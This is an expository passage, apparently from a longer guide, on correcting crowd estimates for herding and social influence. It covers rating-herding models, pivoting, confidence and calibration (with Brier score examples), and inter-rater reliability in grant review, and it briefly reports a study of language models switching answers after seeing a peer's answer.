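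*Debiasing Social Wisdom* (2013), an earlier paper by Das, Gollapudi, Panigrahy and Salek, uses a model of how opinions form to estimate each person's tendency to conform. To improve the crowd estimate, it takes those tendencies into account when choosing whose opinions to sample. The paper analyses how many people the method needs for a given level of error, and tests it on synthetic data and data from online experiments.

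The inversion magnifies random slips in the reports, and it magnifies them more for people who conform more. If the slips have a standard deviation of 5 cents, they add an error of about 6 cents to the recovered judgment of someone whose k is 0.8, and 25 cents for someone whose k is 0.2. An analyst limited to a small sample should therefore prefer people who conform less.

This introduces a bias if independent-minded people hold different opinions from everyone else, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked 602 people to guess the number of objects in a jar, then showed them a supposed average of earlier guesses. The 231 who ignored it had made much the same first guesses as the 371 who changed their guesses, and were no more accurate. But in the experiments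 by Jayles and colleagues, students who gave little weight to others' estimates started out more accurate.

In a social network, people see different figures because they have different contacts. Das and colleagues describe a standard model by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which

expressed opinion = (w × innate opinion + Σ wⱼ × neighbour j's expressed opinion) / (w + Σ wⱼ).

Here w is the weight on a person's own innate opinion and wⱼ the weight on neighbour j. This is the same averaging formula with k = w/(w + Σ wⱼ) and the neighbours' weighted mean as the figure seen. *Role of conformity in opinion dynamics in social networks* (2014) tries to estimate everyone's conformity from their expressed opinions and a map of who is connected to whom, without any independent scores. It treats this as a constrained optimisation problem and validates its algorithms on synthetic data and on Twitter. The estimates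 depend heavily on the constraints, because a single expressed opinion from each person is not enough to determine both their innate opinion and their conformity.

### Herding in a history of ratings

Sites such as Amazon record thousands of ratings for a product in the order they arrive. In *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2014) model how the ratings already displayed affect each new one, to separate that influence from the product's inherent value. They fitted the model to large sets of customer ratings collected over time, and could predict from a product's early ratings alone how its ratings would accumulate.

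Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, give a model whose workings are easier to follow. Let α be the share of all users who would privately give a certain rating, and β the share of ratings so far that equal it. If γ is the strength of herding, the next rating takes that value with probability

γ × β + (1 − γ) × α.

Suppose half of all users privately like a product, 80% of its ratings so far are positive, and the displayed share has a weight γ of 0.4 in each new rating. The next rating is positive with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62%. When the displayed share later drops to 70%, the probability falls to 58%. Dividing this 4-point fall by the 10-point fall in the displayed share gives γ = 0.4. The analyst can then subtract 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from 0.62 and divide by 0.6 to recover the 50%.

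So an analyst can estimate γ from a changing display but not from a single snapshot, though the method needs a lot of ratings. Measuring that 4-point difference with a standard error of one point would take about 4,800 ratings at each level of the display, and the standard error of γ would still be 0.1. The method also assumes that private opinions don't drift. If a hotel gets worse, new guests rate it lower and the displayed average falls too, so the analyst may mistake the hotel's decline for herding.

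Xie and colleagues met the identification problem in two models. In the first, they let both γ and the impression that users form from the display vary from rating to rating. They proved that the best-fitting γ is then always 0 or 1, whatever the ratings are, so the fit is meaningless. In the second, they modelled the impression as a mix of the ratings on display and users' true opinions. The share of true opinions in the mix, η, represents how well the reviews that a site highlights reflect those opinions. The impression still changes as ratings accumulate, but γ and η stay constant. The ratings depend only on the product (1 − η) × γ. For example, a γ of 0.5 with an η of 0.2 produces the same ratings as a γ of 0.4 with an η of 0, which means no helpful reviews. They therefore estimate the product, which they call the effective strength of herding.

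In tests on synthetic ratings with an effective strength of 0.8, the error fell to about 10% for the private opinions and 20% for the herding strength after a few thousand ratings. Adding 50 fake five-star ratings made little difference. Xie and colleagues also applied the method to ratings collected in 2013, keeping only the 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels with at least 2,000 ratings each. The average herding strength was 0.366 on Amazon and 0.416 on TripAdvisor.

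Nobody knows what those users privately thought, so the two averages are only as accurate as the model. Xie and colleagues also use a version of the model to predict later ratings on four sites. It did better than an earlier herding algorithm on all four, but on TripAdvisor and Google Local the basic version had larger errors than a model in which users can react against earlier ratings as well as follow them. If some TripAdvisor users do react against the crowd, a single herding strength of 0.416 combines two opposite effects.

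The method recovers the opinions of a population, but not those of any one user. In the example with 80% on display, 62 of every 100 new ratings are positive. The model attributes 30 of these to the users' own opinions and 32 to the display, but it can't identify which ratings belong to which group.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the displayed ratings eventually converge on users' private opinions without any correction if herding stays below full strength, though this can take a very long time. When the site displays a plain average, about 2% of the first rating's error remains after 1,000 ratings if γ is 0.4, and about half remains if γ is 0.9. Giving recent ratings more weight in the average speeds up convergence because the influence of early ratings fades faster. By their model's measure, the right weighting would make convergence 41% faster on Amazon and 62% faster on TripAdvisor.

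### The same person, or the same product, twice

Another way to find k is to compare one person's reports when the crowd's mean differs. Suppose a forecaster reports 100 cents when the mean is 130, and 90 a week later when the mean has fallen to 110. If the private judgment hasn't changed, the 20-cent fall in the mean has lowered the report by 10 cents, so k is 0.5 and the private judgment is 70 cents.

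Two theoretical papers develop this idea for opinions that people declare repeatedly. In the model in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues, 2021), each person has a fixed inherent opinion but may declare a different one to conform, like someone whose social media posts lean toward one party but who votes for the other. The paper proves that when everyone sees everyone else's declarations, an observer can estimate both individual and overall inherent opinions, provided there is no large majority. *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (2023) extends the result to networks of any shape and to people who differ in how well they resist pressure. An observer with the full history of declarations eventually learns everyone's inherent belief and resistance, even if the network is approaching consensus.

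That result holds only eventually, and real histories are short. It also assumes that inherent beliefs stay fixed. If news raises the forecaster's private judgment from 70 to 76 between the two reports, the second report is 93 instead of 90. The same calculation then gives a k of 0.65 and a private judgment of about 84, which is wrong for both weeks. The approach therefore suits political loyalties better than earnings forecasts.

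*When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) compares ratings of the same beers on two beer-rating sites. On a single site, high ratings that follow a high first rating may only mean that the beer is good, and nobody can see how later users would have rated it after a low first rating. Lederrey and West therefore looked for beers that had received a high first rating on one site and a low first rating on the other. Because the beer is the same, a lasting gap between the sites is evidence of herding. They found that a very high first rating raised the second rating by about half a standard deviation compared with a very low one. This method doesn't need a model of private opinions, although users of the two sites may differ in taste.

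### Correct the crowd estimate and leave the individuals alone

Kao and colleagues measure how a crowd's guesses usually relate to the truth, then use that relationship to correct the crowd estimate without trying to reconstruct anyone's private judgment. This requires independent scores on earlier questions of the same kind, with known answers, but none on the new question.

They collected guesses from 812 people about jars holding between 54 and 27,852 objects. Each person saw one jar. For every jar, the logarithms of the guesses roughly followed a bell curve. Both the centre and the spread of that curve rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the true number, J:

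centre = 0.87 × ln(J) + 0.68

spread = 0.16 × ln(J) − 0.30.

For a jar of 1,000 objects, these lines predict a median guess of about 804 and a mean of about 1,112. As with the Zurich students' guesses, the median is too low and the mean too high. The correction uses the lines in reverse to estimate J, the true number of objects, from the guesses. If a new crowd's median guess is 800, its logarithm is 6.68, and (6.68 − 0.68)/0.87 is about 6.90, or roughly 994 objects. This is similar to the division by 0.9 that Jayles and colleagues used, with an added constant. The corrected mean is the value of J for which the two lines predict the crowd's actual mean. A third method, maximum likelihood, finds the J whose predicted curve best fits all the guesses.

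In simulations based on the fitted lines, each of the three methods beat each of five ordinary ones, including the mean, median and geometric mean, 58% to 78% of the time. The advantage was smaller when Kao and colleagues sampled the real guesses, where the corrected mean beat only three of the five. In that test, about 200 earlier guesses were enough to make the corrections worthwhile. With only a few guesses about a very full jar, an ordinary average could still be better.

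The 602 people who guessed the jar of 659 objects also took part in the influence experiment. Each saw an "average" that the computer had set between half and twice their first guess, supposedly based on 1 to 100 earlier guesses. Those who revised their guess gave the average more weight when it was supposedly based on more people and less weight when it was well below their own guess, so a single k would miss both patterns.

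Kao and colleagues used these measured rules to simulate ten rounds of influence in a crowd where everyone sees everyone else's guesses. Maximum likelihood, the best method without influence, became much less accurate, especially for large numbers, while the corrected mean hardly changed. Maximum likelihood probably got worse because it relies on the spread of the guesses. Influence narrows the spread, and a narrow spread normally indicates a jar with fewer objects.

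The corrected mean is probably the most practical of these methods for an organiser who has a record of influenced scores but doesn't know what each person saw. But Kao and colleagues tested its resistance to influence only in simulated crowds, whose members started from independent guesses and influenced one another evenly. If one early guess in a sequence gets half the weight, it could shift the mean itself, and the correction would carry that shift into the final estimate.

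### Independent scores that share public information

Independent scores can have a similar defect even if nobody has seen anyone else's answer. Blind users on Estimize could still see the Wall Street consensus. If each user gives the consensus half the weight in their estimate, it also gets half the weight in the crowd's average, however many users there are. Each user's private information gets a smaller share as the crowd grows.

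Palley and Soll address this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* with a method called pivoting. Each person gives their own estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the other participants. To see why the second answer helps, let s be the figure that the public information suggests, tᵢ the figure that person i's private information suggests, and v the weight on private information. Then

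estimate = (1 − v) × s + v × tᵢ.

When predicting the others' average, this person knows s but not the other people's private information. The best available guess for that information is the person's own estimate, so

prediction = (1 − v) × s + v × own estimate.

Averaging both equations over the crowd and subtracting the second from the first gives

mean estimate − mean prediction = v × (mean private information − mean estimate).

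The gap on the left therefore shows in which direction the private information lies. The simplest version of the method, *minimal pivoting*, moves the crowd estimate in that direction by the size of the gap:

pivoted estimate = 2 × mean estimate − mean prediction.

In the earnings example, suppose the public information suggests 110 cents and the forecasters give it half the weight. Their five independent scores then break down as follows.

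| Private information suggests | Independent score | Predicted average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 90 |
| 60 | 85 | 97.5 |
| 90 | 100 | 105 |
| 130 | 120 | 115 |
| 190 | 150 | 130 |
| **Mean: 100** | **105** | **107.5** |

The pivoted estimate is 210 − 107.5 = 102.5, which halves the crowd's error but doesn't correct quite enough. If the public figure is as reliable as one person's private information, the forecasters have six equally good pieces of evidence between them, and the best estimate is (110 + 5 × 100)/6, or about 101.7. Calculating this exactly requires knowing v, which an analyst could in principle infer from the answers, because the predictions rise by 40 cents as the scores rise by 80. Real predictions are much less regular, which is a good reason to use the simpler formula.

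Palley and Soll ran three experiments. The first controlled how much information people had in common and how much they held privately, and the other two used real-world forecasts. Minimal pivoting significantly outperformed the plain average.

The method depends on people thinking about what others know. If the forecasters repeat their own scores as predictions, the gap is zero and pivoting changes nothing. If they underestimate the others' optimism and predict an average of 100, the pivoted estimate is 110, which is worse than the original 105. Pivoting also can't correct an error in the private information, such as a mistake that everyone makes without knowing others make it too.

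Two-phase collection and pivoting solve different problems. Locking the independent scores keeps participants' answers from influencing one another, but leaves the public figure of 110 with half the weight. Pivoting reduces that weight but doesn't undo herding. If the forecasters have already seen the mean of 105, they will predict 105, and the gap between their predictions and their own scores doesn't reveal what they knew privately. To get both benefits, an organiser can ask for the prediction in phase one, along with the independent score. This improves the crowd estimate but doesn't make the private judgments any purer, since a forecaster who takes the Wall Street consensus into account is still judging without the other participants' answers.

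### When the private judgments leave no trace

All of these methods need reports that depend at least slightly on what people privately think. Xie and colleagues give an example in which they don't. A product deserves an average rating of 4.36 out of 5, but the first user gives it a 1 and every later user copies the earlier ratings. The average stays at 1 however many people rate the product, and the record would look the same if everyone privately thought the product was terrible. Their proofs exclude this case by assumption. In the inversion, this case corresponds to k = 0, which would mean dividing by zero.

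A full information cascade has the same effect when people choose between a few options. The choices made before the cascade began still carry some information, but those made afterward add none, however many there are.

Recovery can fail in practice before k reaches zero. With k at 0.04, two forecasters whose private judgments differ by 10 cents will submit reports only 0.4 cents apart, and a site that rounds to whole cents may store the same number for both. No later analysis could then recover the difference. The organiser would have to collect new estimates from people who haven't seen the earlier answers.

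## Interpret a change in confidence

Private scores that an analyst recovers from influenced reports are less certain than scores the organiser collected directly, however sure the participants felt. *Stated confidence* is how sure participants say they are, as a percentage, a rating or a range. *Statistical uncertainty* is how far off the crowd estimate might be, which the analyst calculates from the scores. Stated confidence can rise while statistical uncertainty grows, and it can fall while statistical uncertainty shrinks.

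In the earnings example, the five independent scores have a mean of 105 cents and a sample standard deviation of about 31. Dividing 31 by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 14 cents. If everyone moves 40% of the way to the mean, the same formula gives about 8 cents. The extra precision is false because the group has no new information about the company. The formula assumes independent errors, but the revised scores all depend on the same mean.

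Suppose the analyst has only the revised scores and corrects for herding by dividing each score's distance from 105 by 0.6. The standard error goes back up to 14 cents. If the analyst knows only that the right divisor is between 0.5 and 0.7, the standard error could be between 12 and 17 cents. The correction makes the analyst less certain even though no participant has become less confident. Disclosure can also make the analyst less certain if it drives scores apart, as it did in 9% of the trials that Pilgrim and Becker analysed.

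Participants' confidence can fall after disclosure if, for example, they discover that others disagree with them. Correcting the scores for herding doesn't change the confidence participants reported, but comparing their reports with a control group's can change the conclusion about disclosure's effect. Suppose average confidence rises by 2 percentage points after disclosure and by 5 points in a control group without disclosure. Average confidence rose in both groups, but disclosure left it 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

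### Rising confidence in Zurich

The students in the Zurich experiment rated their confidence from 1 (very uncertain) to 6 (very certain) after their first and fifth answers to each question. Nobody saw anyone else's rating. Lorenz and colleagues found that confidence rose substantially and significantly compared with the control condition, whether students saw the mean or every answer. The crowd's error did not fall significantly, so the students' growing confidence was a poor guide to the crowd's accuracy.

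In the sessions that Lorenz and colleagues present as examples, confidence rose among students who saw every answer but fell among those in the control condition, who saw none. Some of the overall difference between the conditions may therefore come from control students losing confidence as they answered the same question five times without new information.

The result also doesn't show that each student was wrong to feel surer. The students rated their own answers, and Farrell pointed out that these became more accurate on average. Whether their confidence rose too much depends on how often answers at each confidence level were right before and after disclosure, which can't be determined from the comparison with the crowd's error.

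### Agreement raises confidence

*Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) measured how confidence changes when people see one other person's answer. In the experiment, 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions, such as the length of a river. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6, saw the estimate and confidence of a randomly chosen person from an earlier experiment, and then gave a new estimate and rating, for a total of 885 interactions.

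The table groups the interactions by the distance between the two estimates, as a percentage of the participant's own estimate. The second column gives an example for someone whose own estimate is 100.

| Distance | Other estimate | Usual response | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 120 | Kept their own estimate | Rose about half the time if the other person was equally or somewhat more confident |
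| 30% to 110% | 150 | Compromised if the other person was equally or somewhat more confident | Mostly unchanged, but rose about half the time if the other person was at least three points more confident |
| Over 110% | 250 | Kept their own estimate unless the other person was much more confident | Fell almost 70% of the time among people who had started at 5 or 6 |

People often became more confident when the other estimate was close to theirs, even though they usually kept their original estimate. They revised their estimates most when the other estimate was a moderate distance away, but their confidence mostly stayed the same. A change in confidence is therefore a poor measure of how far someone has followed the crowd.

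The 70% figure warrants some caution because people who started at a confidence of 6 couldn't go any higher, no group answered twice without seeing another estimate, and very distant estimates were uncommon. But confident people did not usually lose confidence when the other estimate was close, so the scale's upper limit is unlikely to explain the whole drop in confidence.

The experiment's distance measure also understates some large disagreements. A positive estimate below one's own can't be more than 100% away, so the most distant category includes only estimates more than twice one's own. If someone answers 1,000 and sees 100, the difference falls in the middle category, even though one estimate is ten times the other.

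Before people saw other estimates, the highest confidence rating was a useful sign of accuracy. In the earlier experiment, where 52 people answered alone, 80% of answers with a rating of 6 were within 30% of the truth, compared with 61% for a rating of 5 and 47% for a rating of 4. After people saw other estimates, the errors of highly confident people became more scattered, and Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that high confidence had become a sign of consensus rather than accuracy.

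The researchers also turned the results into rules and simulated 52 people meeting in random pairs for 300 rounds. When enough people happened to hold similar answers, they became more confident, which made them more persuasive and drew others toward the same answer. The answer most people settled on had no significant correlation with the truth. The simulation assumes that people keep following the same rules after many meetings, which the experiment didn't test.

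### Discussion with little change in confidence

Gürçay found that people could become more accurate without becoming consistently more confident. University of Pennsylvania students answered 16 questions twice, in three conditions of 92 to 96 students each. In two conditions, they discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10 between answers. One of these conditions paid students for their own accuracy, and the other paid them for the accuracy of their group's median. In the third, a control, students answered alone both times.

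In both discussion conditions, individual accuracy improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions. Confidence rose significantly on eight questions when students earned money for their own accuracy, but on only two when they earned it for the group's accuracy and one in the control. Median confidence fell on a few questions in all three conditions, but the tests could detect only increases.

This result may not conflict with the Zurich result, because participants answered different questions in the two experiments. Each member of a discussion group had to say how many of the other members would do worse than they would. That number need not rise when everyone becomes more accurate. In a group of nine with no ties, the correct answers run from 0 to 8 and always average 4. When discussion leads several members to the same estimate, the correct average drops below 4, because members who tie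 don't do worse than one another. Members could therefore honestly report a lower average after discussion while feeling surer of their estimates.

The control group instead rated confidence from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". An analyst can compare changes within each group, but can't subtract the control group's change from the discussion groups' change because the scales differ. Gürçay's results show that confidence in outperforming other people doesn't necessarily rise with accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about whether people felt closer to the truth.

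### Lower confidence when social information is unreliable

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were less confident when other people's answers reached them with errors. In the experiment, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but the instructions warned that it might be wrong. From the second round, participants also saw the other members' previous estimates, but not their confidence ratings.

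In one condition, the computer displayed those estimates correctly. In another, it added a separate random error of up to 5 units for each viewer. In the last, it altered each estimate once and showed everyone the same result. Confidence was lower in both conditions with added errors, by about half a point in a model that accounted for other influences.

However, the half-point difference is between groups that saw other people's estimates in different forms. It doesn't measure a fall in confidence from before disclosure to after it, and no group continued without seeing other estimates. Everyone had also read a warning that the information about other people might contain errors. An organiser therefore can't use the difference to estimate how much confidence would fall if participants saw accurate scores.

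The study is more useful for explaining what affects people's confidence. People were less confident when their peers' estimates were more spread out or when their own first estimate had been further from the thermometer reading. But members of a group tended to be more confident when their first estimates were wrong in the same direction, mainly when each viewer saw separate errors. Groups with a larger shared error at the start also made larger errors later. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that a shared bias can make a group's answers look coherent.

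These patterns poorly predict any one person's confidence. When the researchers fitted their confidence model to some groups and applied it to others, the correlation between predicted and actual confidence was only 0.085. An organiser can't rely on such a model to decide why a particular participant became less sure.

### Possible explanations of a drop

An organiser cannot explain a fall in average confidence from the two averages alone. The table gives a test for each of five explanations.

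| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People learned that others disagreed | People with similar first scores and confidence who randomly saw close or distant scores | Confidence falls more after distant scores |
| People corrected their overconfidence | Confidence and the percentage of correct answers in each phase | Confidence moves closer to the percentage correct |
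| The organiser asked twice | Disclosure group and no-disclosure control | Confidence falls equally in both |
| Regression toward the mean | People with the same first confidence in both groups | The most confident fall and the least confident rise, equally in both |
| People used the scale differently | Ratings and willingness to bet on the answer | Ratings fall but betting doesn't |

The first two explanations can both be true. Someone who learns that several informed people disagree has good reason to be less confident, especially if they started out overconfident. To test whether disagreement caused the drop, an organiser can show each participant a few randomly selected scores from the crowd, which varies what people see without deceiving them. Judging whether the drop was justified also requires the correct answers.

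The control group shows how much of a drop comes from asking twice, as long as both groups answer the same confidence question.

Regression toward the mean can't by itself explain a fall in the average of a whole group. Suppose everyone is equally likely to report 70% or 90% each time the organiser asks. On average, those who first said 90% will drop by 10 points and those who first said 70% will rise by 10, so the overall average stays at 80%. Regression can produce a fall when an analyst looks only at people who started out very confident, or when less confident people drop out before phase two.

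Participants are more likely to change how they use the confidence scale if they see one another's ratings, as they did in Gürçay's discussion groups. Someone who chose 5 when moderately sure of an answer may see that other people reserve 5 for answers they know, and choose 4 the second time without feeling any less sure. Asking participants to bet on their answers is a useful check because the consequences of the bet don't depend on how they interpret the scale.

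*Echo Chamber Confidence*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an experiment that measured confidence with both ratings and bets. Advice raised participants' confidence ratings when it was selected based on their own opinion, but not when it was selected independently. Participants also bet on their final estimates more often when the selection depended on their opinion (58% of the time, compared with 42%). Because the ratings and bets agree, it is less likely that the difference in confidence only reflects how people used the rating scale.

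### When lower confidence is an improvement

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 100 companies will beat the Wall Street consensus. Before disclosure, the forecaster is 80% confident in every prediction, but only 60 are correct. After disclosure, the forecaster keeps the predictions but lowers the confidence in each to 65%. Accuracy is still 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. The forecaster is now better *calibrated*, meaning the stated probabilities are closer to how often the predictions come true.

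A *Brier score* measures the improvement. For each prediction, it takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. Lower averages are better. At 80% confidence, each correct prediction scores 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, so the average is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.280.

At 65%, the same calculation gives 0.243. But if 80 of the predictions had been correct, the forecaster would have been right to be 80% confident, and dropping to 65% would have made the score worse.

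| Correct predictions | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 65% confidence | Effect of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.280 | 0.243 | Improvement |
| 80 of 100 | 0.160 | 0.183 | Deterioration |

The test needs many questions. If the 100 results are independent, the standard error of a 60% success rate is about 5 percentage points. The original 20-point gap is then clear, but the remaining 5-point gap could easily be chance. Asking 100 people about one company would provide much less evidence, because a single surprise could make most of them wrong at once.

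Average calibration can also improve while confidence becomes less useful for telling good predictions from bad ones. Suppose the forecaster was originally 95% confident in 50 predictions, of which 40 were correct, and 65% confident in the other 50, of which 20 were correct. Average confidence is again 80% and overall accuracy 60%. If the forecaster then gives every prediction 65%, the average gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but the confidence scores no longer show which half is more reliable. The average Brier score is 0.243 both before and after, because losing that distinction exactly cancels the gain in calibration.

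An organiser should check the success rate at each level of confidence as well as the overall average. For 80% ranges, the organiser should count how many contain the true value. If only 60% do, participants should widen their ranges, and a fall in confidence would be welcome.

### Confidence and movement toward the crowd

Confidence before disclosure is a better guide to movement than the change in confidence afterward. In the temperature experiment, more confident people moved less toward their peers in the next round. Gürçay proposed a simple model in which confidence determines the weight on the crowd. If c is the number of group members a person expects to outperform and n is the size of the group, then

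revised estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median.

The model predicts that someone in a group of nine who expects to beat four others would move five-ninths of the way to the median. Its predictions were more accurate than people's first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions, and less spread out on all of them. But moving everyone partway to an accurate median would produce both results even if confidence had no effect, so these tests don't show that confidence determined how far each person moved.

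Language models also switch answers more readily when they start out less confident. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) compared multiple-choice answers before and after a model saw a peer's answer, mainly using GPT-4o mini. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to an answer. On average, the model switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second most likely answer, and 29% when the peer gave its least likely one. Switching to the second most likely answer significantly reduced accuracy on some factual tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano also switched more often to their second most likely answer than to their least likely. Part of the link with confidence arises because the study reports changes of answer but not changes in confidence. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 40% and 35%, moving 3 points from the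 first to the second changes its choice, while a model at 90% and 5% would need a shift of more than 42 points. The 2026 temperature experiment did compare confidence, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both reported less confidence when their peers' estimates contained added errors, although GPT-4o mini's answers stayed almost perfect. These are all older models, so the switching rates may not apply to current ones.

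A drop in confidence can accompany any amount of herding. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the company's earnings at 70 cents, are 80% confident of being within 20 cents, and then see a mean of 105 cents.

| Forecaster | Revised score | Weight on the crowd | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 65% |
| B | 84 | 0.4 | 65% |
| C | 105 | 1 | 90% |

A and B lose the same amount of confidence, but only B changes the estimate. C adopts the crowd's figure and becomes more confident. An analyst who used falling confidence to measure herding would count A as a follower and miss C.

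The drop also doesn't show whether B's private judgment was better than the revised score. If the company reports 100 cents, B's error falls from 30 cents to 16. If it reports 72, the error rises from 2 cents to 12. B's confidence falls from 80% to 65% in both cases. Asking B in phase two how likely each score is to be within 20 cents of the reported figure would show which one B now trusts more, but B could still trust the less accurate one.

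## Interpret reliability scores

*Reliability* measures how consistently raters or panels score the same items. An analyst calculates it from scores on several items, unlike confidence, which participants report themselves. Reliability can't be calculated from forecasts for a single company, because there are no differences between companies for the forecasters to detect. Grant review provides the best evidence on how disclosure affects reliability, because many funders ask reviewers to score proposals alone, discuss them and score them again.

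### From one rater to the mean of many

A common measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that a value of 0.75 means 75% of the variance comes from the grant applications and 25% from everything else, such as who reviewed them.

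Suppose the scores for a set of proposals have a variance of 1. Differences between proposals account for 0.3 of it, and disagreement among reviewers of the same proposal accounts for the other 0.7. The intraclass correlation is then 0.3, which is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores. Averaging five reviewers leaves the 0.3 alone and divides the 0.7 by five, so proposals account for 0.3/(0.3 + 0.14), or 68%, of the variance in the averages. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the same answer in one step. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of n raters is

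nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A ρ of 0.3 is realistic. *The present and future of peer review* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at 0.34 on average. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

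Reliability can be low even when raters give similar scores. At the Foundation Dam, scores differed from the application's mean by an average of only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the closest agreement among the four funders. The foundation also had the lowest single-review reliability, because its applications all received similar scores and there was little difference between them to detect. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers in a European Union scheme and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. When nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can agree closely without reliably identifying the best.

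### Which scores the figure compares

| Comparison | What the analyst needs | What can raise the figure besides true differences between items |
|---|---|---|
| Raters within a panel | Several members' scores for the same items | Shared error, and members' influence on one another |
| Separate panels | Scores for the same items from panels that never met | Errors common to all the panels |
| The same rater twice | Two scores from each person for the same items | The person's lasting preferences, and memory of the first score |

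The no-disclosure control group in a two-phase study provides the third comparison, test-retest reliability. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) found no earlier reports of it for grant reviewers. In the study, 605 experienced reviewers were asked to score short summaries of mock proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. The second form used verbal labels instead of numbers to make reviewers less likely to repeat a number from memory. Average test-retest correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, depending on the summary.

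Those figures compare reviewers of a single summary. They measure how consistently some reviewers scored more generously than others both times, but not whether a reviewer would rank a set of proposals the same way twice. The study's figures for agreement between reviewers, 0.61 for a summary with no weaknesses and 0.26 to 0.28 for the others, are each based on six scores given to one summary. These numbers aren't comparable with the Norwegian ones, which are based on comparisons across thousands of applications.

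### Twenty raters who agree

With 20 raters and a ρ of 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 6/6.7, or about 0.90. If the raters share a perception of the true differences between items, their average is an excellent guide to those differences. But their scores could have the same correlation of 0.3 if they all favoured fashionable topics and fashion had nothing to do with quality.

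In that case the 0.3 is a correlation between errors, r. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors, n raters then have the same expected squared error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 20 raters and an r of 0.3, this *effective number* is 20/6.7, or about three.

| Raters | Reliability of the mean, if ρ = 0.3 | Effective number of raters, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
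| 5 | 0.68 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 3.3 |

Adding raters moves the reliability toward 1, but the effective number of raters never exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Mixtures of truth and shared error are also possible. If true differences make up a third of the variance the 20 raters share and error makes up the rest, the reliability is still 0.90, but true differences account for only 30% of the variance in the averages. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, because all of them produce the same pattern of correlations.

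### How disclosure raises reliability within a panel

Disclosure adds another source of agreement. Suppose each of the five reviewers with a ρ of 0.3 sees the panel's mean for every proposal and moves 40% of the way toward it. The scores move closer together, just as diversity fell from 780 to about 281 in the earnings example. Reliability calculated from the revised scores is 0.61 for one reviewer instead of 0.30, and 0.89 for the mean instead of 0.68. But each proposal's mean is unchanged, so the means can't have become more informative.

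Comparing separate panels avoids this mistake. If two panels of five score the same proposals without meeting each other, the correlation between their averages is 0.68 both before and after disclosure. The correlation can fall if one member dominates, as when reviewers speak in random order and each moves halfway to the mean of the earlier scores. The first speaker then has 49% of the weight, as in the earnings example.

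| How the five reviewers score | Reliability of the mean, calculated within panels | Correlation between two panels' means |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All see the mean and move 40% toward it | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| In turn, each moving halfway | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The last row has the highest agreement within panels and the lowest between them. Each panel has largely agreed with whoever spoke first, and different panels have different first speakers.

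### Agreement within and between grant panels

In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested this with 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), divided into four panels of 8 to 12. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer-research applications. In each panel, three members scored each application alone, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. Following NIH practice, the panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores. After the discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members scored privately.

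The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Preliminary, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Final, three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
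| Final, all panel members | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Alpha is close enough to an intraclass correlation for a rough check with the Spearman-Brown formula. For three independent reviewers with a reliability of 0.090, the formula predicts agreement of about 0.23 between panel averages, almost exactly the observed value. For ten members with a reliability of 0.665, it predicts 0.95, but the observed value was slightly below zero.

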